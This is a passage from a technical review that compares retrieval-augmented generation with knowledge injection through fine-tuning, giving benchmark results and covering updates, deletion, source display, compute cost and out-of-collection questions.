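| PA-RAG | 92.7 | 74.1 | 84.7 | 64.2 |
| DKL | 92.1 | 79.3 | 86.6 | 73.8 |

Based on calculations from these scores, the search missed the right passage for about 135 questions. DKL answered roughly 34 more of those questions correctly than the original model did, which is about three quarters of its overall gain.

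Each model has its own table of token vectors, and some tokens that mark the turns of a chat are new to the base model. DKL therefore uses the instruction-following model's table when it trains the base model. Without this step, accuracy on missed passages was only 73.1%. DKL also adds synthetic question-answer pairs to the training text, which together have about half as many words as the manual. Pairs from the first three chapters also improved answers about the last two, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments would suggest.

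DKL's gain of 25 points on missed passages is the largest in the paper. On a second manual, the same measure rose from 36.1% to 46.1%, and on ten articles from QuALITY it rose from 14.7% to 21.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, DKL raised accuracy on the first manual from 45.9% to 67.4%, but PA-RAG reached 69.6%. These scores count only correct answers, so the rest could be false answers or abstentions.

Injection can also make a model worse at using the text in its prompt. On the QuALITY articles, PA-RAG lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 59.0% when the search had found the right passage. Bhushan and colleagues traced some of these errors to uneven training questions. One source discussed short-term and long-term risks of AI, but most of the synthetic questions asked about the short-term ones. When asked about long-term risks, the trained models often answered with short-term ones, even when the passage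 in the prompt described the long-term risks. DKL, which relies less on synthetic questions, scored 83.9% on the questions where PA-RAG scored 59.0%.

Adding injection to RAG also lowered accuracy for all three models in Ovadia and colleagues' news test. Prompt distillation, by contrast, gained about two points when combined with RAG. A developer combining injection with RAG should therefore test the trained model both with and without the right passage in the prompt.

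### Updating, deleting and showing sources

If Tarnby Kettles moves its workshop again, someone can update a RAG system by adding a new memo to its collection and removing or dating the old one. Otherwise, the search may return the old memo and cause the kind of error FiD-RAG made about Thierry Henry. Injection requires more training, which can make the model less accurate on facts from earlier rounds. When Xu and colleagues added news articles in stages, up to 100,000 in total, accuracy after full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to 12%. RING stayed above 30%, but it also needs training for every update.

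In *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026), a model with two billion weights answers questions using documents that a larger teacher model writes. If the collection has nothing relevant, the teacher writes an encyclopedia-style section on the topic and gives it an expiry date, which may be minutes away for a price or years away for a stable fact. Evolve saves the section for later questions, whereas HALO asked GPT-4 for a new answer each time. Over three sets of questions, accuracy rose from 20–33% to 60–84%, and reuse cut calls to the teacher by more than half. However, a false statement in a section can affect every later answer on the topic until the section expires.

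Deleting a document from a RAG collection removes it from future prompts, although the model may still have its facts in its weights. After injection, a developer can remove a whole set of added weights, such as a LoRA adapter, but cannot easily remove one fact from it. LAG, a method in the RING comparison, trains a separate adapter for each document, so a developer could delete a single document. However, LAG scored only 24.5% on the English questions with Qwen3-8B, less than full fine-tuning, because it often selected the wrong adapter from a large set.

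RAG can show the user the passages in its prompt, so the user can check whether the answer follows from them. An injected model has no such passages to show. RING does write out a passage before answering, but Xu and colleagues warn that it may paraphrase or distort the original. A false answer could then come with what looks like a supporting quotation. For work that requires exact citations, they suggest checking the passage against an external source.

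### Cost and questions outside the collection

RAG takes more computation per question because the model has to read the retrieved text, while injection takes a large amount up front. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading one, so EntiGraph's two passes over 455 million tokens took about as much as reading 2.7 billion tokens. Yang and colleagues placed four chunks of up to 1,000 tokens in each prompt in their multi-hop test. With the same model for both methods, injection on EntiGraph's scale would save computation only after about 680,000 questions, not counting the computation needed to write the synthetic text. For a small collection with few users, RAG takes much less computation.

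Other designs try to keep the prompt short without training the main model. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on private documents writes background information for each question. The system compresses the small model's internal activations into a fixed number of vectors and gives those to the main model instead of text. The added input stays the same size no matter how large the document collection is, but the user has no source passage to check.

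The two methods fail in different ways on questions that the collection doesn't cover. A basic RAG search returns the K closest chunks even when none is relevant. If a user asks about a company that appears in no document, the prompt may fill up with memos about Tarnby Kettles, and the model may answer "Hull". The developer can reduce this risk by setting a minimum similarity score or by checking whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question. For questions that need no documents, the developer can also switch off the search to restore the original model's behaviour.

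Knowledge injection changes the model's weights, which affect every answer, including those about unrelated subjects. The model may have forgotten other facts or learned to guess when it should abstain. The comparisons by Ovadia, Yang, Xu and their colleagues would not detect either problem, because all their questions about recent events came from the collections they used.
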